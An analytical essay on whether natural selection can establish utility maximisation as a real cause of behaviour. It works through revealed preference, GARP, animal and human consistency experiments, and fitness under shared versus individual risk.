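# Can Evolution Show That Utility Maximisation Causes Behaviour?

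## The evolutionary argument and the objection to it

Utility maximisation is a standard assumption in economics. It holds that a person picks the option that ranks highest on a numerical scale called utility. Models of shopping, saving, insurance and much else rely on it. The assumption does not explain where the scale comes from, and economists have mostly taken preferences as given and worked out what follows from them. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, call that habit "creationist" and propose to ask instead how natural selection might have produced people's preferences.

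Arthur Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, asked why utility functions should exist at all. He answered that they let an organism respond well to situations too new or too complex for natural selection to have produced a response in advance. Herbert Gintis, an economist who hoped to give all the human sciences one model of behaviour, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Towards a Unity of the Human Behavioral Sciences*, Gintis (2006) argued that any evolved life form is likely to choose consistently over some range of actions, and that the economist's model of choice therefore applies to it.

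Geoffrey Hodgson, an institutional economist, thinks these arguments fail. In *Altruism and morality*, an essay in Gintis's honour, Hodgson (2025) names three of Robson's papers and a second 2006 article by Gintis, *Behavioral Ethics Meets Natural Justice*, and says that such claims "do not pass muster". It is "trivially true", he argues, that evolved behaviour is consistent with some utility function, because one can always find a function that fits. The evolutionary economists would instead have to show that utility maximisation is "a useful causal account of behavioral motivation", and Hodgson doubts that anyone has.

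Much of this disagreement depends on what it means to have a utility function. Economists have meant several different things by it, and the evolutionary argument seems much stronger under some of these meanings than others.

### Steak or fish

Hodgson uses the example of someone in a restaurant choosing between steak and fish, and it will do for all the basic terms.

A utility function assigns each option a number so that the chosen option has the highest number available. If the diner orders steak, a function that gives steak 2 and fish 1 fits her choice. So does one that gives steak 500 and fish minus 3, because only the order of the numbers matters.

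When a choice involves risk, the spacing of the utilities matters as well as their order. Suppose the diner can't tell in advance whether the fish will be fresh or stale, and that fresh fish has a utility of 10, stale fish 0 and steak 7. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of a gamble's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the fish has an 80 per cent chance of being fresh, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is higher than the steak's 7. With a 60 per cent chance it is 6, and she should order steak. If steak had a utility of 2 instead of 7, the three outcomes would rank in the same order, but she would take the fish at 60 per cent.

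One can also work out the spacing from her choices. The chance of freshness at which she no longer cares which plate she gets (70 per cent here) fixes where steak lies between the best outcome and the worst. Gintis sets two conditions for applying the model. The first is that such a point exists for every outcome between the worst and the best. The second is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The full theory needs further assumptions, but this is how one gets the numbers.

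The argument so far relies only on revealed preference, which is preference inferred from choices alone, with no claim about mental states. If the diner orders steak when she could have had fish, she has revealed a preference for steak, whether she loves steak or is following her doctor's advice.

Fitness, unlike utility, means reproductive success. The simplest models measure it by expected offspring, and more general ones by the long-run growth of a type, meaning all the individuals who share some inherited trait. Small differences in growth add up. If one type grows 1 per cent faster per generation than its rival, after 700 generations the ratio of its numbers to the rival's will be about a thousand times what it was at the start. Schulz notes that a number of authors have tried to connect biology and economics through an analogy between fitness and utility. But people can rank options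 without wanting to reproduce, as a diner who never wants children does when she prefers one dish to another. As Gintis says, organisms do not maximise fitness directly. They have needs, drives, pleasures and pains, and in a stable environment acting on these brings them close to maximising it.

There are two ways to explain why she ordered the steak. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism inside the organism. For example, she was hungry, she smelled the food from the kitchen, and some process in her brain led her to order it. An ultimate explanation gives the reason selection favoured the trait. Perhaps ancestors with a taste for rich food left more descendants. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, says that economists ignored ultimate drivers for decades, and describes newer models that combine the two kinds of explanation. In these models, individuals have evolved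 preferences that determine their behaviour, which in turn determines their evolutionary success.

The two levels of explanation are easily confused, and the philosopher Jack Vromen objected early on that Robson confused them when he wrote of nature dictating choices. Vromen argues in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that genes are not proximate causes of behaviour. They influence how a brain develops, and the brain then produces the behaviour. An ultimate explanation can therefore be correct and still leave us ignorant of what went on in the diner's head. That doesn't make ultimate explanations second best. Robson points out that we currently learn more about why animals help relatives from the evolutionary advantage of doing so than from neurology.

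### Three things "utility" can mean

Robson and Robalino use a classification that Robson developed with Larry Samuelson. It has three notions of utility, each of which adds a claim to the one before it.

Representational utility is just a way of describing choices. The diner has it only in the sense that her orders fit a certain pattern. A model built on it is an as-if model, which predicts behaviour through steps that need not take place in the agent. A robot programmed always to order the steak would have representational utility in the same sense as she does.

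Substantive utility is a quantity carried by neural activity that drives choice. On this view, the steak and the fish each produce activity of a certain strength in a diner's nervous system, and she orders the steak because its activity is stronger. That could be false even if her orders were perfectly consistent. Unlike the representational notion, substantive utility also implies that she will make errors. Neural activity is noisy, so a diner who chooses by it should sometimes order the dish she values less. Robson and Robalino regard this as the benefit of taking utility to be substantive, since revealed preference alone gives little reason to expect such errors.

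Hedonic utility is substantive utility that is also felt as pleasure. On this view, something like anticipated or remembered enjoyment tips the diner towards steak. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham, and Robson used the word "utility" in this sense in 2001. By 2025 he was more careful; he and Robalino argue for substantive utility but offer the hedonic version "in a more tentative spirit". The publisher's description of Robson and Samuelson's new monograph, *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (2026), goes slightly further, mentioning neuroscientific evidence that points to "a cardinal or hedonic interpretation of utility" (cardinal means that the spacing of the numbers is real, not just their order).

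Hodgson's criticisms apply to different kinds of utility. His complaint about conceiving of people as "pleasure machines" applies only to hedonic utility, while his claim that some function always fits is about representational utility. Neither criticism addresses the claim that a quantity in the brain, felt or unfelt, determines what the diner orders. He rejects that claim too, but on the separate ground that the brain evidence doesn't support it.

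Economists have extended utility maximisation to rats, and Gordon Tullock extended it to everything "from bacteria to bears". Hodgson takes this wide scope as a sign that the idea has no content specific to human beings. I think he is right about the representational notion, which fits the robot as easily as the diner. But a mechanism can be widespread and still be a real cause, as hunger is a cause of eating in both bears and people.

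### What would count as a cause

Hodgson asks for a causal account of motivation but gives no test for one. A workable definition is that an account is causal if it names an internal state, and changing only that state would change behaviour in the way the account predicts.

In an easy case from his restaurant example, a diner who usually has the steak sees an alarming television report about mad cow disease and switches to fish. The belief that beef is dangerous passes the test, because she orders fish if she acquires the belief while her hunger, her budget and the menu stay the same, and she goes back to steak if someone persuades her that the report was wrong.

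The explanation that she ordered fish because fish had the higher utility gives us nothing to intervene on if utility is representational. Fish gets the higher number because she ordered it, so nobody can raise the number first and then watch what she does. Amartya Sen, whom Hodgson quotes, made the same complaint about explaining behaviour by preferences "which are in turn defined only by behavior". Several defenders of the rational choice model accept the point. Gintis and Dirk Helbing wrote in 2015 that the model "expresses but does not explain" preferences, and the legal scholar Richard Posner called economic rationality a matter of consequences, not states of mind.

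Substantive utility, by contrast, can pass or fail the test. For the diner discussed earlier, steak is worth 7 on a scale from stale fish at 0 to fresh fish at 10. If some pattern of neural activity carries that 7, strengthening it until it carries an 8 should make her require an 80 per cent chance of fresh fish before giving up the steak, where 70 per cent used to be enough. Many real interventions on the brain fall short of this demanding prediction. Robson mentions that electrically stimulating one part of the hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain, induces feeding, while stimulating another part suppresses it. This shows that the hypothalamus is among the causes of feeding, but not whether it holds a quantity by which an animal compares one food with another.

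The mechanism need not be conscious. Robson describes a 1997 experiment by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues in which people drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid small gains with occasional moderate losses, for a net gain on average. The other two paid larger gains with occasional very large losses, for a net loss on average. Healthy participants began to favour the good decks before they could say why, and changes in their skin's electrical conductance showed that they were already reacting against the bad ones. Participants with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, showed no such reaction and kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood why those decks were worse.

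Robson concludes that the emotional response is both sufficient and necessary for choosing correctly, at least in situations like this one. That is a bit strong, because the experiment compares people with and without brain damage, and such damage may change other things besides the emotional response. But the experiment does show people making good choices before they are conscious of reasons for them. This also weakens an argument of Hodgson's. He cites experiments in which people report conscious sensations about half a second after the neural events, and uses them against the view that reasons and beliefs primarily drive action. They may well count against that view, but they don't count against substantive utility, which could have its full effect before the diner notices that she has decided.

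### The argument in four steps

None of these authors lays the evolutionary argument out quite so baldly, but the version that Hodgson attacks goes like this:

1. Natural selection favours organisms that make certain choices.
2. Those choices fit a utility function.
3. So the organisms carry such a function inside them.
4. So the function moves them to act.

The dispute is about steps 3 and 4. Hodgson does not object to step 1 in general; he wants more evolutionary explanation in economics, particularly of morality. He does not deny step 2 either, but he objects that it is too easily established to support anything.

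That complaint is fair if step 2 is only the claim that some function or other fits. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, makes a stronger claim. He considers individuals who must learn which of several unfamiliar gambles to take, and ties their utility to the rate at which they can expect to produce offspring. He finds that any rule that does as well as possible whatever the gambles turn out to be must have "this precise utility function" implicit in it. This isn't trivial, because an organism could easily behave in ways that fit some other function and not this one. But Robson adds that the function must be implicit "in a revealed preference sense", which makes it a fact about the pattern of choices and leaves the argument at step 2.

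Step 3 requires something inside the organism. Vromen saw more than twenty years ago that consistent choices don't establish this, because behaviour that genes fix completely, with no weighing of options, can also satisfy revealed preference theory. A diner whose only rule is to order beef whenever there is beef will choose with perfect consistency without assigning numbers to the options. Gintis seems to overlook this in saying that the needs, drives, pleasures and pains that guide an organism are "precisely the agent's preference function". They may produce behaviour that such a function describes, but the question is whether any of them works by assigning values to options and comparing them.

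An organism could carry the function without acting on it, so step 4 needs its own argument. Some activity in the diner's brain could track how much she values each plate but contribute nothing to her choice, perhaps because it arises only after she has decided. Robson and Robalino recognise this and insist that utility drives choice "rather than being merely a ghostly reflection of it". Their substantive utility amounts to steps 3 and 4 together. The four steps don't require any claim about pleasure.

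Hodgson's objection therefore shows that step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, but not that step 3 is false. Hodgson more or less grants this when he denies that utility maximisation is a tautology, since he says the theory might be true if utility existed. Someone who believes in substantive utility needs support for it beyond the fit between choices and a function. They could argue that selection would have favoured organisms built this way over others, or they could look for the quantity in the brain and try changing it.

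## When a utility function can always be found, and when it cannot

The proof that any behaviour fits some utility function is short. Suppose the diner can order steak or fish at the same restaurant on Monday and Tuesday, and she orders steak on Monday and fish on Tuesday. If we count the same dish on different nights as different options, she had four: steak on Monday, fish on Monday, steak on Tuesday and fish on Tuesday. We can assign 1 to the two she chose and 0 to the other two. Her order then has the highest value available each night, which is all a utility function requires. The same method works for a diner who tosses a coin, for a robot, and even for a stone, if we assign 1 to staying put.

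An even simpler function gives every dish the same number on every night, which describes her as indifferent between all dishes. Whatever she orders, nothing else on the menu has a higher number, so her order fits. Neither function helps predict what she will order on Wednesday, because the first has no entry for Wednesday until she has ordered and the second allows any order.

*Zombie Rationality*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, gives a proof by contradiction. Suppose that some series of actions maximises no utility function. An agent who wants only to annoy economists who model people as rational could get one unit of utility from performing such a series and none from doing anything else. Performing the series would then maximise her utility, which contradicts the assumption. The proof is valid, but it assumes that any function can be a utility function, including one that depends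 on the calendar date.

Defenders of utility theory often reply, especially in online debates about rationality, that a utility function has to cover what someone would have chosen from menus she was never offered, as well as what she actually chose. Someone who would take steak over fish, fish over salad and salad over steak has no utility function over the three dishes, because steak would need a higher utility than salad and also a lower one. So having a utility function rules out some combinations of choices.

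This is right, but only if steak is the same option on every menu. Otherwise we can include the menu in the description of the dish, as we did with the night in the first recipe. "Steak when the alternative is fish" gets a 1, "steak when the alternative is salad" gets a 0, and the preferences no longer form a circle. Whether utility maximisation rules out any behaviour therefore depends on what counts as the same option.

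### Purchases that no function fits

Economists who test the theory decide in advance which utility functions to allow. In the standard test, the options are bundles of goods, utility may depend only on the quantities in the bundle, and more is always better. Because only quantities count, utility can't depend on the date, and because more is always better, the function can't give every bundle the same number.

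Two shopping trips are enough to refute the theory under these rules. In the first week, steak costs $1 a pound and fish costs $2. A shopper buys 2 pounds of steak and 4 of fish, written (2,4), and spends $10. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 pounds of steak and 2 of fish, (4,2), again spending $10.

In the first week (4,2) would have cost her only $8, so she could have spent the other $2 on two more pounds of steak and had (6,2). She bought (2,4) instead, so (2,4) must rank at least as high as (6,2). But (6,2) ranks above (4,2), because it has more steak and the same amount of fish, so (2,4) must also rank above (4,2). In the second week (2,4) would have cost $8, and the same reasoning puts (4,2) above (2,4). So no function that always assigns higher utility to more food can account for both purchases.

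Economists say that a buyer directly reveals a preference for one bundle over another if she buys it when the other would have cost no more. The preference is strict if the other would have cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any chain of these preferences that leads from a bundle back to itself and contains a strict one. A weaker axiom, WARP, forbids only such chains between two bundles, like the shopper's. The two axioms are equivalent when there are two goods, but with three or more a buyer can satisfy WARP and still violate GARP through a longer chain.

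In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is exactly the right condition. As *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) states the theorem, a continuous and increasing utility function fits a set of purchases if and only if the purchases obey GARP. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an equivalent version that turns the search for a function into arithmetic. One looks for a number U for each purchase and a positive number λ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases i and j,

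Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ × (how much more bundle i would have cost than bundle j, at j's prices).

Here U is the utility of what she bought, and λ is roughly what an extra dollar was worth to her at the time. On each occasion, what she bought on the other occasion would have cost $2 less. The conditions therefore become U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂, so each utility would have to be smaller than the other.

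If she had bought (4,3) in the first week and (3,4) in the second, she would have passed. Each bundle costs $10 at the prices she paid and $11 at the other week's prices, so she would never have chosen one bundle when she could afford the other. One utility function that fits these choices takes the bundle's cost at each week's prices and subtracts 10 from the smaller. Both of her bundles score 0, and nothing she could have bought for $10 in either week scores more. The function fits her choices even if she never calculated it.

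Expected utility theory places further restrictions on preferences over gambles. Suppose the diner prefers steak to fish, but would rather have the waiter toss a coin and surprise her than have either for certain. Expected utility can't represent this, because the coin toss's utility would be the average of the utilities of steak and fish, and an average can't be higher than both.

### When is steak a different option?

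All of these violations disappear if one describes the options more finely. If the shopper's goods are first-week steak, first-week fish, second-week steak and second-week fish, then the bundle she bought in the second week was not on sale in the first. She therefore never turned it down, and her choices no longer form a circle. The function s × f⁴ fits her first purchase and s⁴ × f fits her second, where s is pounds of steak and f is pounds of fish. Similarly, the diner who likes surprises has an expected utility function if "steak as a surprise" is a different outcome from "steak".

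These descriptions might be true. The shopper may have wanted mostly fish one week and mostly steak the next, or she may treat a high price as a sign of quality, in which case her utility depends on prices as well as quantities. We can't tell from the two purchases. But if we allow ourselves a new description whenever we find a violation, we can explain every violation away.

*Altruism and morality* makes this point with the restaurant. Hodgson asks whether someone who prefers steak on one visit and fish on another is inconsistent, and answers "Maybe. Maybe not." She may have found the steak worse than she expected, or seen the report about mad cow disease. He concludes that we can't identify inconsistent behaviour empirically, so no evidence can count against utility maximisation.

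That conclusion is too quick, because a change in the diner's beliefs can explain the mad cow case without any change in her utility function. Suppose the steak has an expected utility of 7 and the fish, which has a 60 per cent chance of being fresh, has an expected utility of 6. If the report convinces her that steak carries a 10 per cent risk of an illness with a utility of −20, the steak's expected utility falls to 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 20 = 4.3, and she orders the fish. We can check this explanation without looking at her order by finding out whether she saw the report, asking her how dangerous she thinks beef is, and seeing whether other people who watched it switched too.

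Hodgson's other example is harder. Suppose an experiment shows that someone prefers an option worth $4 to one worth $5. A defender of the theory can say that she enjoys losing or likes to see others win. Redescribing an option in this way makes the theory empty only if the new description has no consequences for any other choice. If she likes to see others win, for example, she should take the $5 when nobody else gains from her taking the $4, and experimenters can test this by offering her that choice.

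Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that one can't judge consistency from choices alone. In one of his examples, a guest politely declines the last apple in a bowl but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Her choices look inconsistent if we don't know she is being polite, because adding a second apple makes her choose an apple over nothing. Hodgson wants this kind of information about motives, which revealed preference leaves out.

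The philosopher John Broome proposed a rule for such cases in *Weighing Goods* (1991). We may count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple is ruder than taking one of two, so the rule lets us count the guest's options as different. It rules out the recipe with the 1s and 0s, because the fact that it is Tuesday doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to prefer fish (although having eaten steak the night before might).

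Broome's rule restores the theory's content, but it requires us to know what it is reasonable to want before we can say whether someone is maximising anything. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter from a philosophical critique of this model, presents the problem as a dilemma. Without a restriction on people's final ends, the theory covers all behaviour and is vacuous. Restricting those ends gives the theory content but leaves some behaviour outside it.

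Broome's rule may not be quite the right one for asking what causes behaviour, since an animal can respond to differences that give it no good reason to respond. A better rule might be to treat two options as different only when there is evidence, apart from the choice in question, that the agent detects the difference and that it matters to her. The mad cow report easily meets this condition, but a change of date alone usually doesn't.

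### How much a passed test is worth

Once the options are fixed, we can measure how much the theory rules out. Suppose someone chooses once from each pair of three dishes, with no ties. There are three pairs with two possible choices each, which makes eight possible patterns. Six are transitive, one for each way of ranking the dishes, and the other two are circular. So a diner who tosses a coin for every pair has a three in four chance of choosing transitively.

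We can turn this into a measure of evidence with a likelihood ratio. That is the probability of what we observed if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Someone who chooses by a fixed ranking is transitive every time. If we see a transitive pattern over three dishes, the ratio in favour of a ranking is therefore 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33. Someone who started out thinking a ranking and coin tosses equally likely should move only from 50 to 57 per cent. The test gets much stronger with more options:

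| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Random chooser is transitive | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% | 2.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% | 8.53 |

With ten options the ratio is over nine million.

The claim that some function fits her choices under some description of the options has a probability of 1 whether she has a ranking or tosses coins. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1 however long we watch her, so Hodgson's "trivially true" claim gains no support from her behaviour. The claim doesn't explain much either, because learning that it is true makes none of the eight patterns more likely. By contrast, a prediction made in advance that she ranks steak above fish and fish above salad picks out one pattern of the eight. If she then chooses that way, the ratio against coin tossing is 8.

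These ratios compare a ranking only with random choice, so we can't use them to distinguish a diner who weighs up the dishes from the one who orders beef by rule.

Tests with budgets can be surprisingly weak. Suppose a random shopper is equally likely to spend any share of her $10 on steak. With the two price lists used above, she has a one in nine chance of breaking GARP, because she must spend less than a third of her money on steak in the first week and less than a third on fish in the second. A pass therefore favours utility maximisation over random choice by a ratio of only 9/8.

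GARP is even easier to satisfy when there are more goods. Crawford and Tian measure the share of all possible spending patterns that obey GARP, using an approach due to Reinhard Selten. In their example with two budgets, the share is 40/49, or about 82 per cent, with two goods and about 95 per cent with three. They prove that for any fixed number of purchases, the share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying from good to good.

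Inconsistent choices are harder to detect when there are more goods. A circle of preferences needs at least one purchase that leans heavily towards goods that were relatively cheap on another occasion. With hundreds of goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread it thinly, and the leanings average out, just as a long run of coin tosses comes out close to half heads. Attaching dates to goods also multiplies the number of goods, and if every purchase gets its own goods, all choices pass the test.

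### Rats with budgets

The economist John Kagel and a group of economists and psychologists ran the best-known animal tests. In their kind of experiment, a rat has a fixed number of lever presses, which serve as its income, and the number of presses needed for each drink serves as its price. Maloney (2004), in *Experimenting to Demonstrate the Law of Demand*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates the design with root beer and Collins mix, a sweet and sour mixer. He may have rounded the numbers for students, but they show how the test works.

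In the first trial the rat has 60 presses to spend. Root beer costs 10 presses a cup and Collins mix costs 5, and the rat takes 4 cups of each. The experimenter then cuts the price of root beer to 5 and the rat's income to 40. This is an income-compensated price change, because the rat can still afford exactly 4 cups of each, but root beer is now cheaper relative to Collins mix. The rat takes 5 cups of root beer and 3 of Collins mix.

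That is what utility maximisation requires. If the rat had moved the other way, to 3 cups of root beer and 5 of Collins mix, it would have violated GARP by choosing a combination it had turned down in the first trial, when it could have had it for 55 presses with 5 left over. A rat that divided its 40 presses at random would violate GARP half the time, so one trial gives a ratio of 2, and ten independent trials would give about a thousand.

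Kagel, Battalio and colleagues report in *Demand curves for animal consumers* (1981) that the animals bought less of a good when its price went up, both with the adjustment to income and without it. The result without the adjustment is much less impressive, because the demand curve of a rat that presses at random also slopes down. On average, such a rat spends half of its 60 presses on root beer, which buys 3 cups at a price of 10 presses and 6 cups at a price of 5. The economist Gary Becker made this point about irrational shoppers in 1962.

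In the 1981 experiments, a price rise for one essential good also tended to reduce consumption of the other essential goods, whereas inessential goods were independent of each other or substitutes. This finding is more informative than the mere existence of a utility function because it constrains the function's shape.

The theory didn't always do well. Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975), in *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, found that large changes in the relative prices of essential goods severely disrupted the animals' behaviour. Rachlin, Green and colleagues, in *Economic demand theory and psychological studies of choice*, describe demand theory as more a definition of psychological utility than a psychological theory. This is quite close to the view of Hodgson, who cites their experiments on rats.

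### Dutch savers and Chinese shoppers

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a similar test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 online rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one, along a line that set how many blue points they had to give up for each red point. A computer later picked one round at random and paid out one of its two accounts, each with an equal chance.

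Of the 1,182 participants, 269 (22.8 per cent) obeyed GARP perfectly. Taken literally, the theory that people maximise an increasing function of the points in the two accounts was false of more than three-quarters of them. But most did not fail by much. Choi and colleagues use Afriat's score, which is the fraction to which a person's budgets must shrink before her violations disappear. For the shopper who bought (2,4) and then (4,2), each $10 budget has to shrink to $8, so she scores 0.8. Someone with no violations scores 1. The Dutch participants averaged 0.881, while 25,000 simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.659. Choi and colleagues report that every random chooser violated GARP.

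So this test, unlike the two shopping trips, is powerful enough for a pass to be informative. A score one standard deviation higher was also associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after the researchers adjusted for income, education and other characteristics.

A perfect score can still come from foolish behaviour. Someone who puts all her points in the blue account every time scores 1, because she maximises blue points. Yet on many rounds the red account would have given her more points with the same chance of being paid. Choi and colleagues found 29 people who did something close to this. To catch such behaviour, they added a copy of each person's choices with the colours swapped, reasoning that the colour of an account shouldn't matter to anyone. This lowered the average score from 0.881 to 0.733. Treating blue and red points as different options had hidden a good deal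 of inconsistency, just as attaching dates to steak does.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested whether people who choose consistently in an experiment also do so in a shop. They studied 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. Each customer made 22 choices about risky payments, like the Dutch ones, and the researchers also had records of the customers' meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months. The average consistency scores were almost the same, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated.

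Despite the similar averages, the results from the experiment and the supermarket also differ greatly. Chen and colleagues compared each customer's score with the scores she would have got with the same budgets but with her spending shares for each good shuffled between rounds or months. By this standard, 77 per cent of customers counted as approximate utility maximisers in the experiment, but only 23 per cent in the supermarket. A customer who spends about the same share on meat every month will score well even when her shares are shuffled, so a high score needn't mean that she was responding to that month's prices.

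Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several different skills. That seems plausible, particularly as a second experiment found low to moderate correlations in consistency (0.25 to 0.41) across choices about risk, sharing money with a stranger and food. It isn't clear that the result counts against substantive utility. A person's brain could compare values in both settings but be noisier in the supermarket, or the person's tastes could change with the seasons. But the result does count against treating a good laboratory score as evidence that people maximise utility everywhere.

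The latest results look much worse for the theory. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, analysed the shopping of 1,664 Danish households during 2015, down to individual barcodes, and calculate that on average households waste almost half of their day-to-day budget. By "waste" they mean that the households' own purchases show they could have got something they preferred for the same money. This is compatible with Crawford's theorem that almost any behaviour passes with enough goods, because the theorem holds the number of purchases fixed. These households shopped on about 130 days each, which gave them far more opportunities to contradict themselves.

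A household's records contain a product's price only for the days when it bought that product, so 98 per cent of the prices are missing, and the figure of one half must depend on how one deals with them. The figure also assumes that the household wanted the same things all year. A family that buys ice cream in July and soup in January, without much regard to price, may be wasting nothing. If the same product bought on different dates counted as different goods, the measured waste would be zero for every household.

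Crawford and Pless also found that people who reported stress or worry made more consistent purchases than others in similar circumstances. They argue that if the inconsistencies were only an artefact of the data, they wouldn't correlate with people's feelings, and that the theory therefore captures something real as well as being useful for prediction. They are probably right that the consistency scores measure something about the shoppers. But that could be attention to prices, as Crawford and Pless suggest, which isn't the same as having a quantity in the brain that the purchases maximise.

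Some evidence also suggests that consistency is not always a sign of good judgement. *On the relation between rationality and consistency* (Caliari, 2026) reports an experiment in which less sophisticated participants often followed simple rules and looked consistent, while more sophisticated ones deliberately randomised and looked inconsistent.

### Can anything refute it?

Economists have long known about the trivial case. *Altruism and morality* quotes Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1937 that "all types of observable behavior might conceivably result" from assuming utility maximisation. A year later he published the work that began revealed preference theory, which looks for behaviour that utility maximisation can't produce. Hodgson also cites Lawrence Boland, who remarked in 1981 that no evidence could refute the claim that people maximise some hidden variable.

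Boland's remark is true because "everyone maximises something" doesn't specify what is maximised. If a shopper turns out not to maximise money, or health, or any increasing function of steak and fish, there is always another candidate. But each candidate can be refuted individually. The Dutch experiment refuted one for most of its participants, without anyone needing to observe utility. So when Hodgson calls the core of expected utility theory unfalsifiable, he is right about the general claim but wrong about the versions that economists test.

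Hodgson replies, with good reason, that the predictions come entirely from the extra assumptions. Every testable prediction that Becker claimed for rational choice needed something besides utility maximisation. That is true, but some very successful theories also need extra assumptions to make predictions. Newton's second law, which says that force equals mass times acceleration, fits any motion if we may invent whatever forces we like, and it predicts no orbit until someone adds a law of gravity. It is useful because one law of gravity covers the moon, the planets and falling apples. A utility function would be useful in a similar way if the same function, fixed in advance, fitted choices in many different situations. The missing correlation between the laboratory and the supermarket suggests that such a function might not be easy to find.

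Hodgson doesn't insist that every scientific statement be falsifiable, and he accepts that the utility framework could help organise more specific explanations. It is less forgivable to use a strong version of the theory to get results and a weak one to answer critics. *Zombie Rationality* quotes the economist John Quiggin accusing the macroeconomist Stephen Williamson of this. According to Quiggin, Williamson relied on the strict textbook version when he wanted conclusions about the economy, but when someone challenged him with evidence, he retreated to a version that is true of any behaviour.

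The evolutionary argument could go wrong in the same way between step 2, that evolved choices fit a utility function, and step 3, that organisms carry the function inside them. To avoid this, its defenders have to say what the options are, and what the utility function depends on, before they look at how the organism chooses. They can do so by describing options by their effects on survival and reproduction, a method economists usually lack. The function that Robson ties to the rate of producing offspring meets this condition.

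## What natural selection implies about choices

We can describe options by their effects on reproduction using a simple model in which organisms reproduce asexually, live for one generation and pass on their way of choosing to all their offspring. Each organism chooses between gambles over how many offspring it will have. We can then work out how fast a type grows if its members take one gamble instead of another.

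Suppose the risk is idiosyncratic, meaning that it strikes each individual independently. In a large population, good and bad luck cancel out, so the average number of offspring is very close to the mean of the gamble. If the mean is m, the type that takes the gamble multiplies by m every generation, and after T generations there are about mᵀ descendants for each founder. The type that takes the gamble with the highest mean will eventually outnumber all the others.

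Organisms mostly choose between things like food and shelter, not between numbers of offspring. Let f(r) be the expected number of offspring of an organism that gets r units of food. A gamble over food then leads to E[f(r)] offspring on average, where E is the probability-weighted average. Selection therefore favours organisms that take the gamble with the highest E[f(r)]. As Robson and Robalino point out, E[f(r)] is the formula for expected utility, with f as the utility function.

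For example, suppose 1, 4 and 9 units of food lead to 1, 2 and 3 expected offspring, so that f is the square root. An even gamble between 1 and 9 units gives an average of 5 units of food but only 2 offspring, the same as 4 units for certain. The fittest organism would give up the gamble for a certain 4.5 units, because each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the one before.

This is a much stronger claim than the claim that some function fits. A biologist could give animals different amounts of food, count their offspring and estimate f without watching them choose. If the animals then preferred the gamble to the 4.5 units, the prediction would be wrong.

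The model leaves out sex and limits on population size, among other things. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, says that the idea that selection maximises fitness "gets a bad press in population genetics", although it remains widespread elsewhere in biology. But the model is good enough to show what kind of conclusion the evolutionary argument can reach.

### When everyone has the same luck

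Aggregate risk, such as the risk of drought, affects everyone of a type at once, as if a single coin toss decided the outcome for all of them.

Suppose that everyone has x₁ offspring after heads and x₂ after tails. If n of the T generations come up heads, each founder has x₁ⁿ × x₂ᵀ⁻ⁿ descendants. Taking the logarithm and dividing by T gives the growth rate per generation:

(n/T) ln x₁ + (1 − n/T) ln x₂

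In the long run n/T approaches the probability of heads, so the type's growth rate is the expected logarithm of its offspring number. With idiosyncratic risk, its growth rate is the logarithm of the expected number, which is higher whenever the outcomes differ.

Suppose each member of one type has either 1 or 3 offspring, with equal probability, while members of another type always average 1.9. The gamblers have the higher mean, 2. If each gambler tosses its own coin, then after 20 generations there are 2²⁰ gamblers per founder, or about 1.05 million, compared with 1.9²⁰, or about 376,000, of the steady type. But if a single toss each generation determines the outcome for all the gamblers, a typical run has ten heads and ten tails, which leaves only 3¹⁰ gamblers per founder, or about 59,000.

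The average over all possible runs of the shared coin is still 1.05 million, but the luckiest 13 per cent of runs account for about 90 per cent of that average. The gamblers have a one in four chance of being ahead of the steady type after 20 generations, and about a 1 per cent chance after 200. Expected offspring is therefore a good measure of fitness only in the simplest models.

### How the fittest type can violate expected utility

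Shared risk alone doesn't conflict with expected utility. If all risks were shared, the best type would maximise E[ln f(r)], which is expected utility with ln f as the utility function. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offers a proof that a population with logarithmic utility will almost certainly end up far larger than one with any other preference.

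But organisms face both kinds of risk, and no single utility function of an individual's own number of offspring ranks the options correctly for both. The gamble on 1 or 3 offspring has to rank above the steady 1.9 when each individual tosses its own coin, and below it when one toss decides for everyone. Yet each individual has the same chances of 1 or 3 offspring in both cases, so expected utility would have to give both gambles the same value.

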